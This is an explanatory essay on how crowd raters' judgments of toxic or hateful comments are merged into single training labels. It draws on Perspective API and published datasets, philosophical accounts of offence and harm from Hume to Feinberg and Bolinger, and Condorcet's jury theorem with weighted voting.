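# Aggregated crowd labels of harmful speech: universal standard or loss of minority viewpoints?

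## How are many people's judgments of harmful speech turned into one label?

Harmful speech loosely refers to the threats, slurs, insults and harassment that websites, and in some cases the law, try to limit because of their effects on people. Large sites receive far more comments than their staff can read, so many rely on classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples to sort new comments. To create these examples, a company or research team asks several raters, often crowd workers from an online marketplace, whether each comment is harmful. The team then merges their answers into one label, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", and trains the classifier on it. Researchers call this merging aggregation and the result a consensus label, a slightly misleading term because the raters often disagree. When they do, the label depends on the merging rule, and the same answers can make a comment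 harmful under one rule and harmless under another.

### Toxicity, hate speech and offence

Raters' answers depend on the question, which varies between projects. Many projects ask about toxicity. The usual definition comes from Jigsaw, the Google unit that built Perspective API, the best-known toxicity classifier. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the conversation.

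*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes toxicity, which covers rude or unreasonable language in general, from hate speech, which targets people for protected characteristics such as race or religion. "Shut up, you moron" is toxic but is not hate speech, while a calm paragraph arguing that the members of some religion are vermin is hate speech even if it contains no swear words. A toxicity score therefore cannot simply stand in for a measure of hate speech, yet Hartmann and colleagues found published studies that use one to answer questions about hate speech without mentioning the difference.

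Offence is something a reader feels. People take offence at blasphemy, swearing and politely expressed political opinions, so a comment can offend without being toxic or hateful. As a dataset label, however, "offensive" tends to mean roughly what others mean by "toxic". In *Toxic Language Detection in Social Media for Brazilian Portuguese*, Leite, Silva and colleagues (2020) count insults and obscenity as toxic alongside hate speech, and note that a series of research competitions uses "offensive" in a similar sense.

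### From comment to classifier

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) give the clearest account of the whole process in *Ex Machina*, which describes a forerunner of Perspective. Working at Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation, they set out to find personal attacks among 63 million comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

They began by choosing which comments to show to raters. In a random sample of 37,611, fewer than 1% were attacks, too few for a classifier to learn from. So they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block, and about 17% of those were attacks. Some enrichment of this kind is hard to avoid, but it can teach a classifier to associate harmless words with harm. Early versions of Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces the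 fault to the training set, where most of the comments that named a race, religion or gender were labeled toxic. The raters may have labeled every one of those comments correctly, but the classifier still learned to treat the identity word itself as a sign of toxicity. To correct this, Jigsaw added Wikipedia articles containing such words as examples of harmless text.

Wulczyn and colleagues then tested several wordings of the question on a set of 1,000 comments and kept the one on which raters agreed most. This is sensible, but it means that the agreement they later measured is partly a result of how they chose the question.

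The raters came from Crowdflower, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each had to get at least 70% of ten test questions right, and more test questions appeared during the work. Because the test treated some answers as correct, it could in principle have screened out people with an unusual sense of what an attack is. In practice it removed only about 2% of contributors, many of whom were probably careless. At least ten raters judged each comment, because experiments showed little gain from adding more. Most comments did not get a unanimous verdict, and agreement was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

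Wulczyn and colleagues compared two ways of merging raters' answers. If seven raters in ten see an attack, majority vote labels the comment an attack and discards the other three answers. The alternative is to record the share, 0.7. They argued that a comment everyone calls an attack is probably different in kind from one that six people in ten call an attack, and that majority vote erases the difference. Their results supported this. For their best type of model, training on shares instead of majority votes raised the correlation between the classifier's scores and the actual share of raters who saw an attack from about 0.59 to 0.68. More surprisingly, including the outvoted answers also helped to predict the majority's verdict. The chance that the classifier would rank a random attack above a random non-attack, as defined by majority vote, rose from 95.9% to 96.6%. This gain is small, but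 it appeared for every type of model they tried.

The choice also changes what a classifier's score means. If the classifier was trained on the share of raters who saw an attack, a score of 0.3 is an estimate that three in ten raters would see one. The same score from a classifier trained on majority votes is an estimated 30% chance that most raters would.

### Perspective API

Jigsaw turned this method into a public service called Perspective. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw's team and women targeted by Gamergate, a wave of online harassment in the video-game world. The meeting convinced the team that abuse makes people give up on conversations altogether, which explains why leaving a discussion is so prominent in the definition. Perspective opened in February 2017, with The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist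 and Wikipedia as its first testers, according to Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments*. A website submits text and receives a number between 0 and 1. The training data initially contained hundreds of thousands of comments. By the 2022 rebuild described in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022), it contained 38 million records in 18 languages, heavily skewed towards English.

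For the main toxicity score, at least ten crowd workers rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, not sure, or not toxic. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) reproduces these four levels from a template for raters. For Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw released to researchers, VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports three to ten raters for each comment, with far more for some.

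The raters judged each comment without the conversation around it. "They should all go home" is harmless beneath an article about an overlong council meeting but menacing beneath one about refugees. The template partly allowed for this by letting raters answer "I'm not sure" for comments that might be toxic depending on the context, but the missing conversation could have settled that doubt. Leaving it out also seems to make raters label fewer comments toxic. In the controlled experiments of *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, raters judged a higher proportion of comments toxic when they had the context.

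The definition that Jigsaw published also differs from the one that the raters worked from. Under the published definition, a comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and must also be likely to drive someone away. The raters' instructions, as Rieder and Skop quote them, cover a comment that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues read this as a change from "and" to "or", so that either condition is enough. On that reading, cheerful swearing between friends is toxic even if nobody leaves, and so is a polite remark that makes some readers leave. The word "otherwise" could also mean that rudeness counts only because it tends to drive people away, but a crowd worker going through a long list seems unlikely to read it that way. Under both versions, the rater has to predict how somebody else will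 react, but neither specifies whose reaction counts, even though a remark about deaf people may drive away only deaf readers.

The meaning of the score is also in dispute. Jigsaw's documentation, which a user quotes on GitHub, describes it as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. A score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" would mean that eight people in ten find it toxic. Researchers have adopted this reading, for example in *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025). Under this reading, the score does not measure severity, so a stale insult that everybody recognises should score higher than a vicious coded insult that only its targets understand.

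Hartmann and colleagues reject the reading of a Perspective score as the share of people who would find a comment toxic. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, a mix that no real comment section resembles, so in their view a score reflects the model's confidence under an artificial assumption, not a count of people. They seem to be right about the scores, but the training labels are closer to Jigsaw's description. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), each label was the proportion of raters who flagged the comment, so six flags from ten raters gave 0.6. The classifier trained on these labels also makes mistakes. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports that Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, although every rater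 in the study had found it not toxic at all.

Perspective was still widely used, and Jigsaw (2021) reported 500 million requests a day. The New York Times used the scores to decide which comments its moderators should read first, and the commenting platform Coral used them to give writers a chance to rephrase before posting. The project page of Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, advised against automated moderation because the models make too many errors. Some customers automated moderation anyway. The gaming platform FACEIT, for example, issued warnings and bans based on the score, which users could appeal to a human moderator. Rieder and Skop worried that the many sites using Perspective might come to share one set of norms.

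Academics also relied on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 90 use it to filter the training text of language models or to grade their output, 83 test it or compare other systems against it, 50 use it to measure toxicity in online discussion, and 18 critique it.

The service will end on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw will not help customers move to an alternative. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. The service's way of asking the question will probably outlast it. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) gives language models nearly the same four options, in nearly the same words.

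### Three flags out of ten

Suppose that ten raters read a comment and three of them flag it as harmful. Under majority vote the comment is harmless. The average of the answers is 0.3. If any single flag is enough, the comment is harmful. The three rules come apart like this over a wide range:

| Raters who flag the comment | Majority vote | Average | Any flag counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | harmless | 0.0 | harmless |
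| 1 of 10 | harmless | 0.1 | harmful |
| 3 of 10 | harmless | 0.3 | harmful |
| 6 of 10 | harmful | 0.6 | harmful |
| 10 of 10 | harmful | 1.0 | harmful |

The average keeps the most information, but a site still has to choose the score at which it acts. With a threshold of 0.7, a common choice among researchers, the comment with three flags counts as harmless, as it does under majority vote. A site that sends every comment scoring above 0.25 to a moderator would catch it.

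The "any flag" rule becomes stricter as the panel grows. If each rater independently has a one-in-ten chance of flagging an innocent comment, the chance of at least one flag is $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%, with three raters and $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, with ten. Under this rule, a large panel will therefore mark many innocent comments as harmful.

Leite and colleagues built ToLD-Br, a dataset of 21,000 tweets in Brazilian Portuguese, with three raters per tweet. They chose 42 raters from 129 volunteers at a Brazilian university, trying to balance sex, sexual orientation and ethnicity. The raters marked each tweet for insult, obscenity, racism, misogyny, xenophobia or hostility to LGBTQ+ people. A tweet counted as toxic if any rater marked it for any of these, which made 9,255 tweets (44%) toxic. Requiring marks from two raters would have reduced the number to 4,424, and requiring marks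 from all three would have reduced it to 1,490, about a sixth as many from the same judgments.

They argued on moral grounds that "if any person feels uncomfortable with a post, it should be flagged". They wanted a classifier that could identify posts offensive "even for a specific group of people". They called the rule risky for systems that punish users or remove posts automatically, but thought it suitable for a system that flags posts for a moderator to assess.

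Of the 138 tweets that at least one rater marked as racist, only 33 were marked by two or more, so majority vote would have removed the racism label from about three quarters. Some of those tweets may still have counted as toxic, because another rater had called the same tweet an insult. Even the "any flag" rule records only the objections of people on the panel. Five of the 42 raters were Black. If tweets were assigned to raters at random, about two in three reached no Black rater.

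The same uncertainty applies to the comment with three flags. The three people who objected may have misread it or clicked in haste, in which case majority vote correctly discards their flags. Or they may be the only panel members who belong to the group the comment is about and who know what it means. The label is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the label alone which explanation is right. It is therefore unclear whether such a label can represent a judgment that everyone shares, or could come to share, and if it can't, whose judgment it leaves out.

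## What would a universal standard of harmful speech be?

When three raters in ten flag a comment and majority vote labels it harmless, there are two ways to defend the label. One is practical: the site had to decide somehow, and majority vote is a reasonable way to decide. The other is more ambitious. It holds that the comment really is harmless, by a standard that applies to everybody, and that the three raters made a mistake. Researchers often call their labels "ground truth", meaning the correct answers that a classifier should learn to reproduce, and the phrase suggests the ambitious defence. That defence needs a universal standard of harmful speech, and "universal" can mean at least four things:

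1. Nearly everyone reacts to a comment in the same way.
2. Everyone who was well placed to judge the comment would agree about it.
3. Everyone ought to agree about the comment, whether or not they do.
4. The same rule applies to everyone, whatever they feel.

Two test comments help to distinguish these. In one, somebody complains about a new neighbour and calls him a slur for Black people. In the other, somebody jokes that Jesus turned water into wine because he had a drinking problem.

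### Does nearly everyone react the same way?

In "On Taste", Edmund Burke thought it probable that all human beings share one standard of taste. He argued that without some common principles of judgment and feeling, people could hardly deal with each other. A shared standard is also plausible for threats and insults, since most people know how it feels to receive one.

Many readers would find the slur shocking, but "nearly everyone" is a high bar. Some readers share the writer's contempt, some have never come across the word, and reactions differ between countries. The joke falls much further short of that bar, because devout Christians may find it painful while many other people will find it mildly funny or just old. *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* (Simpson, 2018) describes several conflicts of this kind, such as those over Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses* and the cartoons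 in *Charlie Hebdo*, where some Muslims took deep offence at material that the political mainstream considered acceptable. For much of the twentieth century, the mainstream itself took offence at comedy like Monty Python's. The share of people who object to the same blasphemous joke can therefore change a great deal over time.

A count of reactions can directly support this kind of universality if the raters resemble the population, report their own reactions, and agree by a large majority. If six raters in ten flag the joke, majority vote labels it harmful even though people do not share a reaction to it.

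### Would good judges agree?

David Hume looked for a more demanding standard in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), "a rule, by which the various sentiments of men may be reconciled". He warned that people agree in words more than they agree in fact. Everybody approves of charity, but approval is already part of what the word means, so the agreement shows little about which acts they would call charitable. Likewise, nearly everyone is against "hate speech", but two people who are equally opposed to it can still disagree about most of the comments in a dataset.

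Hume's solution was to count only the judgments of good critics, who have sound sense and delicate perception, have practised and made comparisons, and are free of prejudice. Their joint verdict is the standard. To show what he meant by delicacy, Hume retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap at the bottom.

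The three raters who flagged the comment could be in the same position as the tasters, noticing something real that the other seven missed. But we know the tasters were right only because the key was found. Without it, they would have looked the same as two men who had imagined the taste, and a comment has no equivalent of the key to show whether the three raters are right.

Slurs come fairly close to having an answer key. Renée Bolinger argues in *The Pragmatics of Slurs* that slurs offend because the speaker chose to use them. A neutral word for the group is nearly always available and competent speakers know this, so choosing the slur signals that the speaker endorses it and what people associate with it. This is why "Henrik is not a kraut" is offensive even though it denies that the word applies to him. A judge who knows the language and the word's history can work this out without consulting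 their feelings, which is a good reason to expect informed judges to agree about the comment on the neighbour.

Hume conceded that two good judges may differ because of their temperament or situation, with neither at fault. *Taste(s) and Common Sense(s)* (Pourhosseini, 2024) quotes him as saying that in these cases "a certain degree of diversity in judgment is unavoidable". His example was a man who prefers Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Similarly, a nun and a lapsed Catholic could both understand the joke, bear nobody any ill will, and still react to it in opposite ways. Hume accepted moral differences much less readily than literary ones, so his concession may apply to how the joke feels but not to whether it was wrong to post it.

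Scholars usually take Hume to want critics whose verdicts converge. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* instead reads him as making the critics' joint verdict the standard because it includes their blameless differences. On that reading, a faithful record of what good judges think of the joke would look more like a spread of answers than a single label.

Counting people's reactions can show what good judges would say only if those people were chosen as good judges on some basis other than their verdicts. The test questions for Wikipedia's raters were a crude attempt to choose good judges, but raters passed by matching answers the researchers had already chosen, so they were still selected by their verdicts.

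### Ought everyone to agree?

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) that someone who calls a wine pleasant means only that it is pleasant to them, while someone who calls a poem beautiful expects other people to agree. In the words that Pourhosseini quotes, the second person claims that "everyone ought to agree with it", not that everyone will. Feloj (2025), in *Kant on Aesthetic Community*, stresses that Kant asks only how universal agreement could be possible, and that showing it is possible does not justify forcing anybody to agree.

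Raters often seem to mean something like this. A rater who marks the slur as degrading isn't guessing how the other nine will vote, and wouldn't withdraw that label after learning that seven of them disagreed. Kant similarly said that a hundred people praising a poem cannot compel someone to find it beautiful.

Both sides of an argument can demand that everyone agree with them. A believer may hold that nobody should joke about Jesus, and a comedian that nobody should mind such jokes. As Pourhosseini points out, Kant's shared norm comes with no definite criteria for applying it, so it can't settle the argument. An argument about the slur is a little easier to settle, because harm is not quite like beauty. Someone who says the slur is degrading can point to the word's history and to how people use it, while someone who says a poem is beautiful can only ask others to read it again.

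A count of reactions neither supports nor refutes a claim that everyone ought to agree. At most, it gives people in the minority a reason to think again, and perhaps it should do the same for the majority. Hannah Arendt, who built a political theory on Kant's account of taste, cared less about unanimity than about judges imagining how things look from other people's positions. A follower of hers would care more about why the three raters flagged the comment than about how many of them did.

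### Does one rule apply to everyone?

In the remaining sense, a standard is universal if it applies to everyone, regardless of how people react to the speech. The rule "Do not refer to people by racial slurs" protects every race and binds every speaker. The comment about the neighbour breaks this rule even if no reader minds.

Liu (2021), in *Toward a Theory of Offense*, argues that to take offence is to judge that somebody has violated a norm one endorses, and that the offence is apt only if the norm is universalizable, meaning roughly that it could hold for everyone. Many white supremacists may be sincerely offended by the civil rights movement, but their offence doesn't deserve the same weight as offence at racial discrimination.

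The joke is acceptable under a common rule that forbids attacks on people for their religion but permits mockery of the religion itself. In *Offending with Impunity*, a 1992 article about racial vilification laws in Australia, Sadurski doubts that this line is as neutral as it looks. He suggests that for a Muslim whose faith is central to who they are, *The Satanic Verses* expressed contempt for them personally, much as a racial insult would, rather than attacking some doctrines. A rule that protected only groups that deeply shape their members' identities might also cover the Ku Klux Klan, since a member may identify with it more strongly than most people do with their nation or church. Sadurski concludes that anyone who protects one such identity and not another is judging which identities deserve protection. Because he is reluctant to let the law make that judgment, he would treat every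 complaint as genuine and then require very strong evidence of harm before restricting any speech about groups.

Under a rule of this kind, raters only have to decide whether the comment breaks it. Counting reactions can't show that the rule is good. If raters set their feelings aside and apply the rule as written, counting their answers can help catch mistakes, since a rater who disagrees with nine others has probably misread something. Many projects mix applying a rule with reporting a reaction by giving raters a definition and then asking how the comment strikes them.

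### Enough overlap for a label

A site that wants one label per comment can use a less demanding standard than any of these. It may be enough for most people to recognise the harm from similar experiences of their own, perhaps after someone explains the context. This weaker form of the shared reaction, or of the agreement among good judges, could reasonably be called "feasible universality".

A message such as "I know where your daughter goes to school" easily meets this condition. The slur probably meets it too, because people who have never been the target of one have usually felt contempt from somebody. A remark like "You speak so well!", addressed to a deaf person, is less likely to meet it, because hearing raters have little in their own lives to compare it with. Even shared experience isn't sufficient. An atheist who has heard strangers mock a dead parent can understand what the believer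 feels about the joke and still think it harmless.

As with the "any flag" rule, how much overlap is enough depends on whether the label is used to send a comment to a moderator or to ban the writer.

### Feinberg's person chosen at random

Legal philosophers faced the same difficulty decades before there were classifiers for harmful speech. Liberals have generally followed John Stuart Mill in holding that the law should restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg added an offence principle. In its final wording, which Simpson reproduces, there is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition if it would probably be an effective and necessary way to prevent serious offence to others. Feinberg's examples include passengers on a bus who eat vomit or mutilate a corpse in front of somebody who can't conveniently get off.

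People can take offence at innocent things, so Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, a chapter of his 1973 book *Social Philosophy*, set two conditions for banning something because it offends. Under the first, reasonable avoidability, an obscene book on a shelf should not be banned, because anyone can leave it closed. The second, the standard of universality, requires that "almost any person chosen at random" in the country would feel the offence, whatever their religion, politics, race, age or sex. He wanted to stop a temporary majority or an interest group from outlawing whatever it disliked.

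This is the shared-reaction sense of "universal", turned into a legal test, and racial abuse tends to fail it. Let $g$ be the target group's share of the population, $t$ the share of that group who take offence, and $o$ the share of everyone else who do. The chance that a person chosen at random takes offence is then

$$s = g\,t + (1-g)\,o.$$

If the group under attack is 5% of the population, and 95% of its members and 20% of other people take offence, $s$ is about 24%. If none of its members took offence, $s$ would be 19%. The group's reactions can change $s$ by at most five percentage points, so $s$ depends almost entirely on how other people react.

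Feinberg saw the problem and made an exception for insults aimed at subgroups, such as ethnic and religious groups. The exception is humane, but it is a large concession, because a randomly chosen person's reaction no longer decides the cases where the target is most likely to react differently from everyone else.

The standard can also fail in the opposite direction, because a prejudice that nearly everyone shares also meets it. One of Feinberg's examples of speech that the law could restrict was a billboard in Times Square promoting gay sex. He had a lurid billboard in mind, but in 1973 a much tamer one might have offended almost anyone chosen at random.

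In *Offense to Others* (1985), Feinberg replaced the standard with a weighing of several factors, which *Rethinking the Offense Principle* (Simester and von Hirsch, 2002) summarises. The seriousness of the offence depends on how intense it is, how many people feel it and how easily they could avoid it. Feinberg weighs this against the value of the conduct to the person doing it and to society, and against whether that person could do it at another time or place. Free expression of opinion counts as socially valuable in itself. The number of people who take offence still matters, but a small number no longer decides the outcome.

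The dispute over Skokie, Illinois, illustrates the difference. Many Holocaust survivors lived in the town, and a neo-Nazi group planned to march there in the 1970s. In *Taking profound offence seriously*, Cohen-Almagor (2020) recalls his distress at the thought of Auschwitz survivors facing Nazis there, and at the courts' failure to grasp their anguish. An American chosen at random would not have felt what the survivors felt. Weighing at least allows a legislator to consider their anguish alongside the value of political speech.

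Simester and von Hirsch object that Feinberg still asks only whether people are upset, and not whether they have good reason to be. If enough people came to find beggars sufficiently irritating, his test could in principle justify a ban on begging. They call the result "aesthetic majoritarianism". They compare a person who can't stand someone else's luminous orange tie: that person has a dislike, but no complaint until they can give a further reason, such as that the wearer chose it to insult the hosts of an Irish society's ball. Insults do supply such a reason, because people have a claim to be free from deliberately demeaning treatment. (Simpson has a separate worry, that regulating offence encourages people to take more of it.)

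### Offence taken and offence warranted

Bolinger makes the objection more precise by distinguishing three kinds of offence. Offence is actual if somebody takes it. It is warranted if the remark morally justifies it, whether or not anybody takes it. It is rational if a hearer's evidence gives them good reason to think it is warranted.

Offence can be taken, rational or warranted without being all three. Suppose a foreign student uses a slur in a friendly greeting without realising that it is a slur. The people he greets take offence, and they are rational to do so, but when they learn of his mistake they will probably agree that the offence was in some sense unwarranted. A remark can also warrant offence when nobody takes any. Bolinger mentions hearers who share the speaker's attitude, don't take the remark seriously or misunderstand it, and a panel of raters could easily include all three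 kinds.

On Bolinger's account, rational hearers match their offence to how bad a remark would be, weighted by their confidence that it was that bad. If a phrase is in fact a coded slur that warrants offence of 10 on some scale, a rater who knows the code reacts with a 10. A rater who thinks there is a 30% chance it is a slur should react with about 3, and one who has never heard of the code with 0. None of them has reasoned badly, but their average is a little over 4, which depends more on how widely people know the code than on how bad the phrase is.

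Raters flag a comment because it offends them or because they guess it would offend others. A site that removes comments presumably wants to remove those that warrant offence, which may not be the same ones. In *The Etiquette of Equality*, Eidelson imagines a law class discussing the US Supreme Court ruling that struck down bans on sodomy. One student repeats a dissenting judge's argument that, by the same reasoning, bans on polygamy and bestiality would fall too. Another student calls the comparison offensive and hints that an apology is due. A show of hands would reveal how many students took offence, but not whether the first student owes anybody an apology.

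Bolinger argues that whether offence is warranted depends on the speaker's intention, whether the words break a taboo, and what people associate with them. A broken taboo alone warrants only shallow offence, as when a child tries out a swear word at dinner. A slur warrants deep offence because it is associated with abhorrent attitudes and practices, even if the speaker means well. This gives some support to treating the two test comments differently. The slur warrants deep offence whoever reads it. The joke breaks a taboo, but it warrants only shallow offence unless the speaker's intention is hostile or the joke is linked to real hostility towards Christians, as it might be in a country where mobs attack churches.

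### Harm that few people notice

Simpson, following the philosopher Douglas Husak, points out that people can suffer harm without knowing it but cannot be offended without feeling it. This difference affects any count of raters' judgments. Raters can report whether a comment offended them, but whether it does harm depends partly on its effects, which they may be unable to see.

Several philosophers argue that hate speech mainly harms people's social standing rather than their feelings. Jeremy Waldron, in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), argues that members of a minority need some assurance that their neighbours will treat them as equals, and that racist posters and leaflets erode that assurance, even among people who never get upset about a poster. Rae Langton, in "Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts" (1993), argues that some speech directly assigns people a lower rank, rather than merely causing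 them to have one. When a legislator in apartheid South Africa declared that Black people were not permitted to vote, the declaration itself took the right away.

An anonymous commenter has no such authority, which looks like a serious gap in applying Langton's account to ordinary abuse. Ishani Maitra tries to address it in "Subordinating Speech" (2012). She describes a man on a crowded subway train who loudly tells an Arab woman that she is a terrorist and should go home. The other passengers hear him and do nothing. Maitra argues that by staying silent, they give him an authority he didn't have before. If she is right, counting objections is a badly misleading way to measure harm, because fewer objections can mean more harm.

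Speech may also change how an audience listens. In an extract in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, Caroline West suggests that racist speech can give its audience beliefs that stop them from recognising what members of the minority mean when they speak. These listeners would be the least likely to notice the misunderstanding.

These arguments describe how speech could harm a group, but it is much harder to show that a particular comment did so. Hidden harm is also easy to allege. A Christian could say that the joke lowers the standing of Christians, but whether that is plausible depends on Christians' position in that country, which raters' feelings about the joke don't reveal. Sadurski accepts that racist speech injures people. He describes a Polish migrant who hears a speech against Poles at a council meeting, says nothing, and afterwards searches every neighbour's face for contempt. But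 he thinks a legal ban needs a closer and better-proven link between speech and harm than such cases provide. A website deciding whether to hide a comment can reasonably accept weaker evidence than a court deciding whether to punish someone, but it still needs some evidence beyond the votes.

People can also perceive harm where there is none. In many places, most people would once have sincerely called a photograph of two men holding hands harmful.

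### Is harm just a matter of how people react?

If harmfulness is nothing more than people's reactions, there is no gap between harm and perceived harm. The simplest view of this kind is relativism, which holds that the joke is harmful for believers and harmless for atheists, and that there is no further question about whether it is harmful. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume reports, as one side of an old debate, the similar view that what each person feels is "the standard of sentiment". Relativism appeals to anyone worried about outvoted minorities because it implies that no majority can prove them wrong.

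Relativism also implies that a minority can't prove the majority wrong, and this is the best objection to it. When a Black rater says that a comment is degrading and seven white raters say that it isn't, the Black rater usually means that the others have missed something. Under relativism, the Black rater is reporting only that the comment is degrading for Black people, which the seven can accept without changing their minds. The problem is worse for a dissenter within a group. If harm is whatever the group takes it to be, the first person to object to a slur that everybody around them uses is mistaken. Feinberg made a related point against the judge Patrick Devlin, who thought that the law may enforce a society's shared morality. Feinberg argued that morality, unlike a state, has no constitution and no clear convention of majority rule.

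A more careful, response-dependent view defines harmfulness by the reactions of a particular class of people in particular conditions, much as one might define red as whatever looks red to people with normal sight in daylight. An individual can then be wrong about whether speech is harmful, just as a colour-blind person can be wrong about the colour of a tomato. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity has this form, since it refers to a reader who is likely to leave the discussion, but it doesn't specify which class of people that reader belongs to.

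*The Idea of the Obscene* (Feinberg, 1980) shows that such definitions can hide several distinct claims. Feinberg begins with the proposal that "obscene" means apt to offend almost anyone, which would put it with words like "amusing" and "disgusting". Someone who calls a thing disgusting normally predicts that it would disgust most people, implies that they are disgusted themselves, and endorses disgust as the right response. But a person can make one of these claims without the others. A moralist may admit that an ethnic joke is amusing, in that most people laugh at it, while insisting that nobody should. Someone else may be alone in their disgust and still maintain that it is fully justified. Feinberg suggests the word "disgustworthy" for the claim that disgust is justified.

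Raters may label the same joke "toxic" for different reasons. One expects Christians to hate it, another was upset by it, and a third thinks people ought to be upset by it. The three labels count equally, although only the third is a judgment that the joke is wrong.

The best objection to response-dependent views concerns the choice of class, meaning the people whose reactions define harm. If the class is defined factually, for example as the adults of a country, harm varies with their prejudices, and a slur becomes harmless once people are used to it, even if getting used to it was part of the damage. The dissertation *Offensive Conduct* similarly objects that the "standard person" in law lacks the vulnerabilities of particular groups. Using the people a comment is about instead, as some legal tests partly do, removes this problem but leaves their reactions beyond criticism. If the class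 is defined as people who react correctly, the definition avoids counterexamples only because it is circular, and the reactions no longer explain what makes speech harmful.

Hume's critics have long accused him of the same circularity. His defenders reply, probably rightly, that good judges can be identified by criteria that don't depend on their verdicts. For harmful speech, these criteria could include knowing the dialect, knowing how people have used the phrase before, and having seen the rest of the conversation. Judges who meet them may still disagree, and someone has to defend the choice of criteria. A crowdwork platform that admits raters by country and approval rating has also chosen a class of judges, though probably without intending to define harm by their reactions.

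## When does counting judgments lead to the right answer?

Even after someone has decided who is qualified to judge a comment, those people may disagree, and a site that wants one label has to combine their answers. A mathematical argument more than two centuries old supports majority vote. The argument is a good one for open threats and insults, but its assumptions about the raters fail for insults that only the targets recognise.

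### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out how likely a jury is to reach the right verdict by majority vote. He assumed that there is a fact to find, such as whether the defendant is guilty. He also assumed that jurors vote independently, so that one juror's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, and that each has the same chance $p$ of being right, which is more than half. For an odd number $n$ of jurors, the chance that the majority is right is

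$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ jurors are right, and the sum covers every $k$ that makes a majority. Under Condorcet's assumptions, $P_n$ rises toward 1 as the jury grows.

If eleven raters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such raters, the figure is about 98%. The best argument for crowd labeling is that many mediocre judges can together beat one fairly good judge.

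The same formula also shows how a crowd can do worse than its members, which can easily happen with coded insults. Antisemites sometimes put three pairs of brackets around a person's surname to mark them as Jewish. To a rater who doesn't know this, the brackets look like an odd typing habit. If each of the eleven raters has a 40% chance of recognising the code, the majority will label the comment harmful only about 25% of the time. With 101 raters, that falls to about 2%.

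A project could fail to notice that majority voting makes some of its labels less accurate. Suppose that 2% of its comments are coded insults, which each rater judges correctly 40% of the time, and that each rater judges the other comments correctly 95% of the time. Moving from one rater per comment to a majority of eleven raises overall accuracy from about 94% to 98.5%, but lowers accuracy on the coded insults from 40% to 25%.

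The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes the general problem that people who are usually right overall may be usually wrong about a particular type of case, such as a trial in which lying witnesses seem honest. In a more realistic version of the theorem that allows for misleading cases, even a very large group is only as reliable as its evidence.

Raters' judgments may also not be independent even if the raters never speak to each other, because they share instructions, a language and often a country, which can lead them to the same mistake. If eleven people read "They should all go home" without the article it was posted under, they are all guessing about the same missing fact. Pay can have a similar effect. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labeling, reports that workers in insecure jobs often give the answers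 they think the client wants, to avoid losing money.

If we look only at comments that share a misleading feature, such as missing context, raters' mistakes may be close to independent. But raters are also most likely to be wrong about those comments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and it is the main reason not to expect Condorcet's assumptions to hold at the same time.

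Taking the average instead of the majority doesn't solve the problem. An average approaches the true value only if people's errors cancel out. Raters who miss the brackets all err towards "harmless", and nobody errs in the other direction to offset them.

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) accept that averaging works well when the correct answer is clear, because the few people who disagree were probably not paying attention. They are concerned about averaging when a comment targets a group that makes up only a small part of the panel.

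### Giving better raters more weight

Condorcet's jurors are all equally accurate, but real raters aren't. If a rater who is right 90% of the time joins two who are right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 79% of the time, so the project would do better to ask the best rater alone.

It would do better still to count all three with suitable weights. In 1982 the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed that, for independent raters, the best weight for someone who is right with probability $p$ is

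$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. A vote from a rater who is right nine times in ten multiplies the odds in favour of that rater's answer by nine. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the project can add the weights on each side and choose the larger total. This assumes "harmful" and "harmless" were equally likely to begin with, and each rater is equally accurate on both.

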